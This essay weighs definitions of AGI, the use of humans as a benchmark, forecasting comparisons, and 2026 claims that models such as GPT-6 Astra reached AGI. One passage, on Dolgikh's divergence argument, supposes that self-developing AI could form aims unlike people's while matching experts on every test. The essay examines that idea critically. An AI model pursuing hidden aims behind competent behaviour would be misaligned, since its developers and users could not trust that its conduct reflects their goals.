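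The argument from invention is stronger because it rests on what people have done. Evolution did not directly prepare people for calculus or aircraft design, so the abilities it gave them must apply far beyond the problems that shaped those abilities. This is good evidence that people are broadly capable, but it does not show that they can learn everything other systems can.

### Tools, writing and institutions

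No single person could design and build a 747, so Hassabis's example is about what people can do together. Pothos and Widdows credit human achievement largely to "communities of knowledge", in which each person relies heavily on what others know. Written language lets these communities extend across the world. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that accounts of AGI differ on whether intelligence belongs to individuals, and that people vary in how many fields they can master.

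Some human limits disappear when we consider groups instead of individuals. A hundred translators can cover a hundred languages, although no one person could learn them all. Yampolskiy thought an AI combining the abilities of the machines of 2020 would outperform any individual on average, but might not outperform humanity as a whole. Dividing the work does not help with every task, however. A thousand grandmasters would probably still lose to the best chess program, since none of them could search as many moves as it does.

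Tools remove more of the limits. If a child's optic nerve were scrambled, engineers might be able to build a device that put the signals back in order. However, if AI also counts as a tool, people can do anything their machines can do, so by definition no machine they control could be more general than they are. A useful comparison could allow people notebooks, libraries and colleagues but not AI. People would then be much more general than any individual without help, but some systems could still learn things that people could not.

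### General enough for the problems that arise

LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly because "general" can mean different things. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, uses "generality" for the ability to handle tasks within the range of human experience, and "universality" for the ability to handle any task practically possible in this universe. Humans are general in this sense almost by definition, but they are not universal.

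Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction to describe human intelligence as general "in a limited sense". This objection is unconvincing. A general hospital does not treat every possible illness, but people call it general because it can treat most of its patients' illnesses. Similarly, human intelligence could be general enough for the problems people face.

It is hard to judge whether human intelligence is general because people mostly notice the problems they are equipped to think about. In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun says that people are general only with respect to what they can apprehend, and gives the example of a gas. People describe it by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the detailed motion of its molecules as heat. That motion could have structure that people are not built to perceive.

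One way to avoid this bias is to consider problems that affect people whether or not they understand them, such as disease, drought and earthquakes. People have developed vaccines and irrigation but cannot predict the day of an earthquake. By this standard, they are clearly quite general. A machine that matched them in everything would be too, but a machine could also be general without doing so. For example, it might cure diseases, manage water supplies and design safer buildings, but be unable to tell a good joke or comfort a frightened child.

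## Whether humans are the right standard for judging machines

Even if people are general enough to serve as an example of general intelligence, comparing machines with them could be misleading. Someone making the comparison may want to know whether a machine's results are as good as a person's, or whether it thinks and behaves like a person. Most objections to the human standard are stronger against comparing thinking and behaviour than against comparing results.

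### The case for the human standard

As Hendrycks and colleagues argue, humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) criticizes human likeness as a goal but concedes that it has an advantage, because any task people can do is possible and probably useful. A researcher who aims for an ability that nothing has ever had may be attempting the impossible.

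People also designed most of the tasks they care about for other people to do. Door handles, tax forms and software menus suit human hands, eyes and memories. A machine that works in an office or a hospital will have to deal with such things, so comparing it with the people who work there gives good evidence of how useful it will be.

A comparison with humans is also easy to understand. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting skill has no natural scale, so readers need comparisons with groups whose abilities they already roughly know, such as the general public or CIA analysts. The US Senate bill on AGI refers to "human intelligence", which a legislator can understand without statistics.

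The human standard is less clear than it seems. Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* reports that in one week of April 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025, while LeCun said human-level AI was still far off. Neither had named a test, so nobody could check who was right. In the same article, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording complains that people view AI systems as similar to humans. Yet his own test for a machine smarter than a person still uses humans as the benchmark, since the machine should handle completely new problems better than they do.

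### Dolgikh's argument from divergence

Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, argues that AI systems able to develop on their own would acquire aims unlike people's and then move further and further away. Likeness to humans would tell an observer little about such a system. The argument has four premises:

- Similar behaviour does not show that two minds are similar.
- A system adapts best to a complex environment when nobody restricts how it changes.
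- A system that changes freely will form its own intentions and reinterpret its original goal.
- Machines change much faster than people, so any initial difference will grow.

The claim about behaviour is well supported. Great apes and some fish pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognize its own reflection. Dolgikh doubts that passing the test means fish have humanlike self-awareness.

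For the claim about restrictions, Dolgikh offers an inequality. Let $\Omega(v)$ be how well a design $v$ does in its environment, $V$ the set of all possible designs, and $V_R$ the smaller set that outside rules allow. Then

$$\max_{v \in V}\Omega(v) \ \ge\ \max_{v \in V_R}\Omega(v)$$

This is true, but the two sides are equal whenever the rules allow the best design. The inequality also concerns the best design that exists, not the best one a search will find. A developer who can test only 100 of 10,000 designs, chosen at random, has a 1 percent chance of testing the best one. If a rule excludes 9,000 bad designs, the chance rises to 10 percent, so a restriction can help a system adapt. Dolgikh admits that free evolution may not be the only route to broad ability.

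On intentions, Dolgikh argues that a goal must be general to guide a system in every situation. The drive to survive makes an animal look for food but cannot specify what to eat, so the animal has to work that out. This shows that an adaptable system chooses how to pursue its goal, but not that it changes the goal, since an animal that switches from berries to fish is still trying to survive. Human evolution gives Dolgikh better support. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception. Selection can therefore produce minds with aims of their own, though this example does not show that it always will.

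The last premise is that the distance between human and machine intelligence grows with the difference in their rates of progress. Dolgikh assumes that somebody could define such a distance. Even then, whether it grows would depend on the direction of progress as well as its speed. Two students who learn arithmetic at different rates end up giving the same answers, and a machine that learned quickly about human aims might move closer to them.

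Dolgikh calls the arguments "semi-formal" and the divergence a conjecture, which is fair. The arguments also concern future systems. According to *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of the paper's published version, current models learn once and then stop.

Even if all four premises are true, some comparisons with humans are still informative. A chess engine is very unlike a person, but its results against grandmasters show how well it plays. If machines diverge from humans, however, it would be less safe to infer humanlike aims from humanlike behaviour. People make that inference when they trust a polite and competent new colleague with the company's bank account. A machine could match experts on every test of ability and still pursue something no expert would, so its developers would need separate evidence about its aims.

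### Human limits and the moving bar

In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues argue that human thinking is not good enough to be the gold standard. Working memory handles roughly 10 to 50 bits a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while signals in a computer approach the speed of light. Psychologists have described more than 200 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to notice and remember whatever confirms an existing belief, and training does little to remove them.

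Moravec's paradox also implies that people are poor judges of which tasks are complex. Multiplying two six-digit numbers feels much harder than recognizing a friend in a photograph, but it takes far less computation. Anyone who judges a machine by how hard its tasks are for people will therefore overrate its arithmetic and underrate its vision.

People can still serve as a point of comparison despite these limits. Engineers still rate engines in horsepower, although engines became more powerful than horses long ago. The limits matter more when a test treats typical human answers as correct, because a machine could then lose marks for avoiding a human bias.

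Korteling and colleagues share Hofstadter's complaint that people raise the bar as AI improves, narrowing "real" intelligence to "those things that only humans can do". Under that definition no machine could be intelligent, since any ability it gained would no longer count. But some revisions correct real mistakes. Many people thought chess required general intelligence until Deep Blue showed it did not. One way to tell a correction from an excuse is to check whether the critics said in advance what would or would not satisfy them, as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3.

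Such lists go out of date quickly. In a 2021 paper, Korteling and colleagues expected that interpreting human language would remain difficult for AI in the near future. Four years later, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson, an economist, worries that the human standard encourages companies to build machines that replace people at tasks they already do (automation) instead of machines that let people do things they could not do before (augmentation). People whom a business still needs can demand a share of what it earns. If machines can replace them, they depend on whoever controls the machines, and may lack the economic and political power to change this. He calls this situation the Turing Trap.

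Several groups have reasons to favour automation. Researchers like copying a human ability because they know the ability is possible. Managers find it simpler to swap a machine into one existing task than to redesign the business. The US also taxes work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top federal rates were 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

Brynjolfsson also thinks that copying people is not ambitious enough. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and tunics, but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. This is a good argument against machines that only repeat existing tasks, but it is weaker against AGI, since a machine that matched human inventors could also develop modern medicine.

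*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have hardly tested it. Brynjolfsson's own example of augmentation is Amazon, which gave customers more choice and book reviews instead of putting robot cashiers in bookshops, but a cashier whose shop closed because of Amazon might well call that replacement. The paper argues that an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation is more to blame than Turing's 1950 test.

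Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, apply the same worry to benchmarks. They argue that pitting one AI against one person steers developers towards systems that work alone. They cite research by Bansal and others in which the most accurate AI did not always make the best partner, because people could not predict when a complex model would be wrong. They propose measuring how much more people achieve with a system than without it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests "centaur evaluations". Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as a cheap first check, then test systems with simulated partners, and save tests with real people mainly for systems close to release.

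Testing teams of people and machines is a good idea, but it is uncertain how much new benchmarks would change what companies build while customers pay for automation. The Turing Trap is also about which machines people should want, not whether comparisons with humans are accurate. If machines that match workers threaten wages, governments have more reason to measure how closely they match.

### Anthropocentric bias

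Comparing machines with humans can also give inaccurate results. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways researchers underrate language models by assuming they work as people do. One is to treat every failure as a lack of ability when something else may have caused it, as when a student who knows the subject panics in an exam. The other is to dismiss a success because the model used a different method from a person's.

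Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences with nested grammar better than language models did. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the other nouns in between. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The earlier gap had come from the difference in preparation.

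This kind of explanation can also be used to excuse any failure. Webb and colleagues reported that models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then used a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without tools. More test scores alone will not settle whether counting is a distraction or part of the reasoning, because that depends on what "analogy" means. A fairer procedure is to decide beforehand what the test should measure, remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the score recovers, as Lampinen did.

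Millière and Rathkopf think the important question about an unfamiliar method is how well it generalizes. A program that looks up sums in a memorized table cannot add numbers missing from the table, whereas one with a general method can, even if no person adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers probably have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. A machine may have abilities that fit none of the human categories.

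### Which humans to compare with

Even an unbiased test needs a comparison group, and the choice of group can reverse the result. Forecasting is a good example because several groups of people have done it, and their forecasts can be checked against later events.

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, ask people and AI systems for the probability of future events. They use the Brier score:

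$$(f - o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The two human groups are members of the general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. On one set of questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the public scored 0.145 and the superforecasters 0.111.

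These scores are for each group's median forecast, not its median member. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50, 70 and 90 percent, and it happens. Their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117, but the median forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. A machine that ties with a group's median forecast may therefore be better than most of its members. A reader made this objection to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. A group's score also depends on how its forecasts are combined. In *AIA Forecaster*, the public's score worsens to 0.159 when the mean is used instead of the median, so a system that scored 0.15 would beat the public's mean forecast but lose to its median forecast.

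The table shows how AI did against different groups. The ForecastBench results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* and its July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench entries with prices on prediction markets and similar sites, which combine many people's judgements.

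| Comparison group | How AI did |
|---|---|
| The public's median forecast | The best models were ahead by October 2025 |
| The superforecasters' median forecast | The best systems were statistically level by July 2026 |
| A team of ten Metaculus professionals | A team of the ten best bots was statistically level in summer 2026 |
| The best individual professionals | Four of the ten beat every bot in summer 2026 |
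| Market prices | No system had clearly beaten them by August 2026, and nor had the superforecasters |

By mid-2026, AI had forecast better than the public, matched a group of experts, and done worse than the best individuals in different contests. The contests used different questions, so their results cannot be placed on a single scale. Of these comparisons, the market price comes closest to a forecast by humanity as a whole, though some traders may be bots.

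The right group to compare AI with depends on the decision. A person choosing between a chatbot's forecast and their own guess needs a comparison with ordinary adults. A bank that employs forecasters should compare AI with those forecasters. For someone who can look up the market price, an AI forecast is useful only if it adds information beyond that price.

### Whether people and machines had the same conditions

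ForecastBench tested people and machines under different conditions. Karger and colleagues prepared the questions ten days before the deadline to leave time for a survey of people, but gave AI teams only 24 hours. People answered 200 questions, while the models answered those and 800 more. Superforecasters could search the web, and many AI entries had their own search tools. These differences seem reasonable, since a program, unlike a person, can answer a thousand questions in a day.

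The age of the human forecasts is a bigger problem. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its 2026 comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that the institute admits grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair, especially since AI entries could combine several models.

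Good Judgment also reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model could score well by copying those prices, which would reveal little about its own forecasting ability.

The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old forecasts by using new human ones each season. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over the bots fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026. This supports the claim that AI teams have roughly caught up with expert teams, at least on the kinds of questions Metaculus asks.

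Many benchmarks give readers too little information to judge whether a comparison between humans and AI is fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes a check of 101 AI vision benchmarks. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for it. Even when the conditions are known, they can differ greatly. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), human contestants at an international olympiad had five hours for three problems, while the AI had a single response per run.

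The human baseline may even include AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, two people attempted each task with a flexible four-hour limit and the option of using an AI coding assistant. The AI system did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. This comparison is sensible for an employer, whose staff would use such an assistant anyway, but it cannot show how the AI system compares with an unaided person, which is what most definitions of AGI require.

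## Whether current AI systems meet the definitions

AGI arrived years ago by some definitions and is still far off by others. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time were already general. Those models made many mistakes, but they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

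Most people who use the term AGI mean AI that can do a wide range of tasks and do them well. In 2026, four academics and two technology executives said that AI could now do this.

### The Nature commentary

In a February 2026 commentary in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models have human-level general intelligence. They start from an informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Readers discuss this definition in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

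Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that Chen and colleagues look for breadth, meaning ability in areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each area. They do not require a system to be perfect, master every field, think as people do or surpass them. No person is perfect or masters every field, so they consider it unfair to demand either of a machine.

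They then sort the evidence into three levels.

| Level | What a system has to do | Have language models reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, reason competently about creative and practical matters | Yes |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and few people could |

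Chen and colleagues point out that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, and they want to judge machines the same way. They add that there is already more evidence of intelligence in language models than anyone asks of a person. But little evidence is enough for a person because human abilities tend to go together, whereas GPT-5 could discuss a novel and remember nothing about it in the next session. Olympiad medals are therefore not enough for a machine, because the evidence also has to cover the abilities that everyone takes for granted in people.

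Much of the commentary answers objections, including some critics' claim that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. They call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, finds this puzzling, since their own definition measures machines by what humans can do. Because the definition is limited to cognitive abilities, a machine can meet it without having muscles, but it is less clear that it can do so without the judgement needed to control them.

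Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not set their own goals. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed only to answer questions accurately. Another commenter, Will Conner, objects that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the comparison does not rule this out. An oracle could meet the commentary's definition of AGI but not the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

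One reply to the complaint that language models need far more examples than children compares two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one year. This is a good point about skill, but it will not persuade anyone who accepts Chollet's definition, by which the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge.

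### Replies to the commentary

Several critics reject the commentary's reliance on behaviour. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces that reliance to functionalism, a theory that defines minds by what they do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table containing a suitable reply to every possible message, which would converse perfectly without being at all intelligent. He concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations.

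Good conversation is not the same thing as intelligence, because a look-up table of stored replies could converse well without being intelligent. But a look-up table is a poor description of current models, because a model has produced a proof that no one had found before, and nobody could have stored that proof in advance.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that only the human mind is a true black box, because nobody fully understands how it produces intelligent behaviour. Engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting the next token, and Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of the models' behaviour. For Vannacci, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. This test is too strict. Every program does what its mechanism makes it do, so no program could pass, although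 Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. By the same reasoning, a complete theory of the brain would seem to remove the grounds for calling people intelligent.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in Nature. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the commentary mistakes good test results for the flexibility that AGI originally meant. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is good evidence that a model can agree with people for different reasons, and the models' confidence in those cases is a weakness that would matter in real work.

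Some of their other arguments are weaker. They cite studies from 2023, which are very old for evidence about AI systems, to show that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs. They also treat economic definitions as a recent weakening of the term AGI, although Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about human work.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether the commentary's question makes sense. It calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. This is the most convincing of the replies because it fits systems with uneven abilities, such as GPT-5.

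### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). According to Axios, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

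In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman was vaguer about the date. He said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold", a claim that is hard to refute because it specifies neither a definition nor a model. By then nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had been reached. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu Jiangfeng, 2026) reports that shortly before the release, Sam Altman called the word extremely ill-defined and came close to dismissing it as a marketing term.

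The Stratechery interviewer suggested that a real AGI might need to keep learning after training. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to them, and that it is a detail whether it stores memories in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in a file of notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature in Codex, the company's coding product, that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier material. Burnell and colleagues would probably count such notes as memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues might not.

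On September 6 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, went further and posted that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web (2026), no head of so large a company had yet said so flatly that a specific model qualifies as AGI. TechSpot notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, noting that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). The March claim at least used a definition, though a strange one, while Huang gave none in September.

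Marcus responded within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). Huang did, since Nvidia benefits if people believe that more chips lead to AGI. That motive does not make his claim false, but the missing definition is a more serious problem because nobody can check the claim without one.

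Other researchers were also unconvinced. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there were surely trivial things an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not.

Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than Goertzel but did nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system can have human-level intelligence without doing anything a skilled researcher couldn't, so only his point about creativity counts against Astra.

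### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10 the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed for general intelligence, and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test or a threshold. The table below shows the results it gave besides Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, and adds OpenAI's figures for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

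| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | Not listed | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

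Wu observes that Astra does best when the rules are clear and somebody can verify the answer, but still often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. Astra scores lowest on AutomationBench, which is also where it improved most over its predecessor, with more than twice the score.

These percentages do not show how Astra compares with people. Its 41.4 percent on AutomationBench would be superhuman if office workers scored 30 percent, but poor if they scored 95 percent. The OSWorld figure also includes credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra may have fully completed fewer than 72.6 percent of the tasks.

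Astra had no result of its own for some of the proposed tests. The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. The Society's list also includes the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. Astra is software, so it would need a robot to take the physical parts of these three tests.

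### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The AGI Society's comparison includes a list of ten tasks that Marcus cited in response to Huang. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up the list for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They specified success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In brief, the tasks are to:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
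- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies without obvious falsehoods
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
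- convert mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check

On a generous count, AI systems have completed three of the tasks. Astra has converted a major new proof into a form that a computer can check, but the task covers proofs in general. It also learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although those are much simpler than most commercial video games. The best candidate for a prize-worthy discovery is a different OpenAI model's solution to a famous problem in mathematics.

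The evidence on the other seven is weaker or missing. OpenAI quotes a legal software company that praises Astra's work, but a customer's endorsement is weaker evidence than a test. Astra's best result on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, was 74.1 percent, which is lower than "reliably" suggests. A system might manage some of the remaining tasks if it were tested properly, so the count of three includes only what AI has demonstrated and may understate what it can do.

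Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. This is a fair complaint, because three of the ten require prize-winning work. A system that did the other seven would still need to produce a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery to pass, which hardly any person could do. Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to these tasks from the definition that Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list well before Astra existed, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to it.

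### What one model can do and what a laboratory can do

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it.

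Astra also contributed to new results on prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes, which had not changed for more than 80 years.

These proofs counter one argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who had dismissed earlier AI solutions partly because some open problems remain unsolved through obscurity rather than difficulty. Navier–Stokes is not obscure. Its solution could also count as the kind of breakthrough that Chen and colleagues placed at their superhuman level. But mathematics is one field, and a proof is little evidence of whether the system that produced it could run an office or remember events from the previous week.

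The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what a different OpenAI model did. Combining the best scores of different companies' models can mislead in the same way, by describing a system that does not exist. Astra scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench (41.4 percent to 31.4 percent) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2 percent to 65.0 percent).

Whether several models can qualify as AGI together depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", so a company's models might satisfy it together. Hendrycks and colleagues give their ten scores to a single system. A product that passes each task to whichever of a company's models is best at it would be one system, but it would still need testing as a whole, because it might choose the wrong model or lose information when passing work between models.

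### The verdict under each definition

Since September, OpenAI has released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. The table assesses current AI systems against each definition, using the best evidence available by late 2026.

| Definition | What it requires | Best current evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Language models since about 2023 | Met |
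| Turing test | Passing as human in conversation | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks, with a person's breadth and depth | Expert results in many fields, but gaps such as long-term memory | Met according to Chen and colleagues; disputed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 percent across ten mental abilities | 57 percent for GPT-5; no official score for newer models by August 2026 | Not met when last measured |
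| Burnell and colleagues | A profile of ten faculties, with no pass mark | Nobody has scored a real system | Untestable for now |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4 percent on AutomationBench; robots still limited | Not met |
| 2023 Microsoft agreement | The ability to earn about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI was operating at a loss | Not met; no longer in force |
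| Nilsson | Acceptable work in the jobs people do for pay | Good results on some office and programming tasks | Not met for most jobs |
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold, only a score | Nobody can calculate the score exactly | Untestable |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Learning anything a person can, as efficiently | Nearly perfect scores on the games in ARC-AGI-3 | Not shown |
| Wang | Continuing to adapt with limited knowledge and resources | Models that keep notes during a task | Untestable for now; no agreed test |
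| Bennett | Adapting as broadly as a human scientist, with little data and energy | Proofs of problems that people had chosen | Not met |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning to beat humans at any human task, and learning useful tasks they cannot do | Superhuman results in some fields | Not met |
| OECD | Level 5 on all nine scales | Mostly levels 2 and 3, in ratings from 2024 | Not met when last measured |
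| Coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Robots that do some household chores | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | About three, from more than one model | Not met |

Small changes in wording would alter several verdicts. If OpenAI's charter covered only work at a computer, robots would no longer matter, and a system whose AutomationBench score rose as fast as Astra's might soon meet the definition. Someone would still have to compare the system with human workers. Legg and Hutter's score, however, would remain impossible to calculate unless its formula were replaced.

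Originality may be the hardest requirement to meet. Bauschard describes a thought experiment by Hassabis, in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it can work out general relativity on its own. According to Bauschard, Knoop also regards invention as the main remaining gap. Solving Navier–Stokes took great ingenuity, but mathematicians had already defined the problem, whereas Einstein had to decide what question to ask as well as answer it.

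Landgrebe and Smith would reject every claim that AGI has arrived. In October, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeated their argument that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They also hold that contaminated training data, badly designed tests and deliberate optimization have compromised the best-known benchmarks. Contamination is a real problem, but it cannot explain how an AI system proved a theorem that nobody had proved before.

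Their main argument is about open-ended environments that are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past may not show what can happen next. This is a good reason to expect any system to make mistakes in such environments, but people make mistakes there too, and a human-level machine would only have to do as well as they do. It would not need an exact model of a person to do this, just as a chess program does not need a model of Kasparov to play chess.

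Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a vaguely specified destination, which causes many disputes, but only once people arrive. Travellers a thousand miles from the Alps can agree to head for the mountains without deciding where the mountains begin. Once they reach the foothills, some will say they have arrived and others will want to keep climbing, though they are all in the same place.
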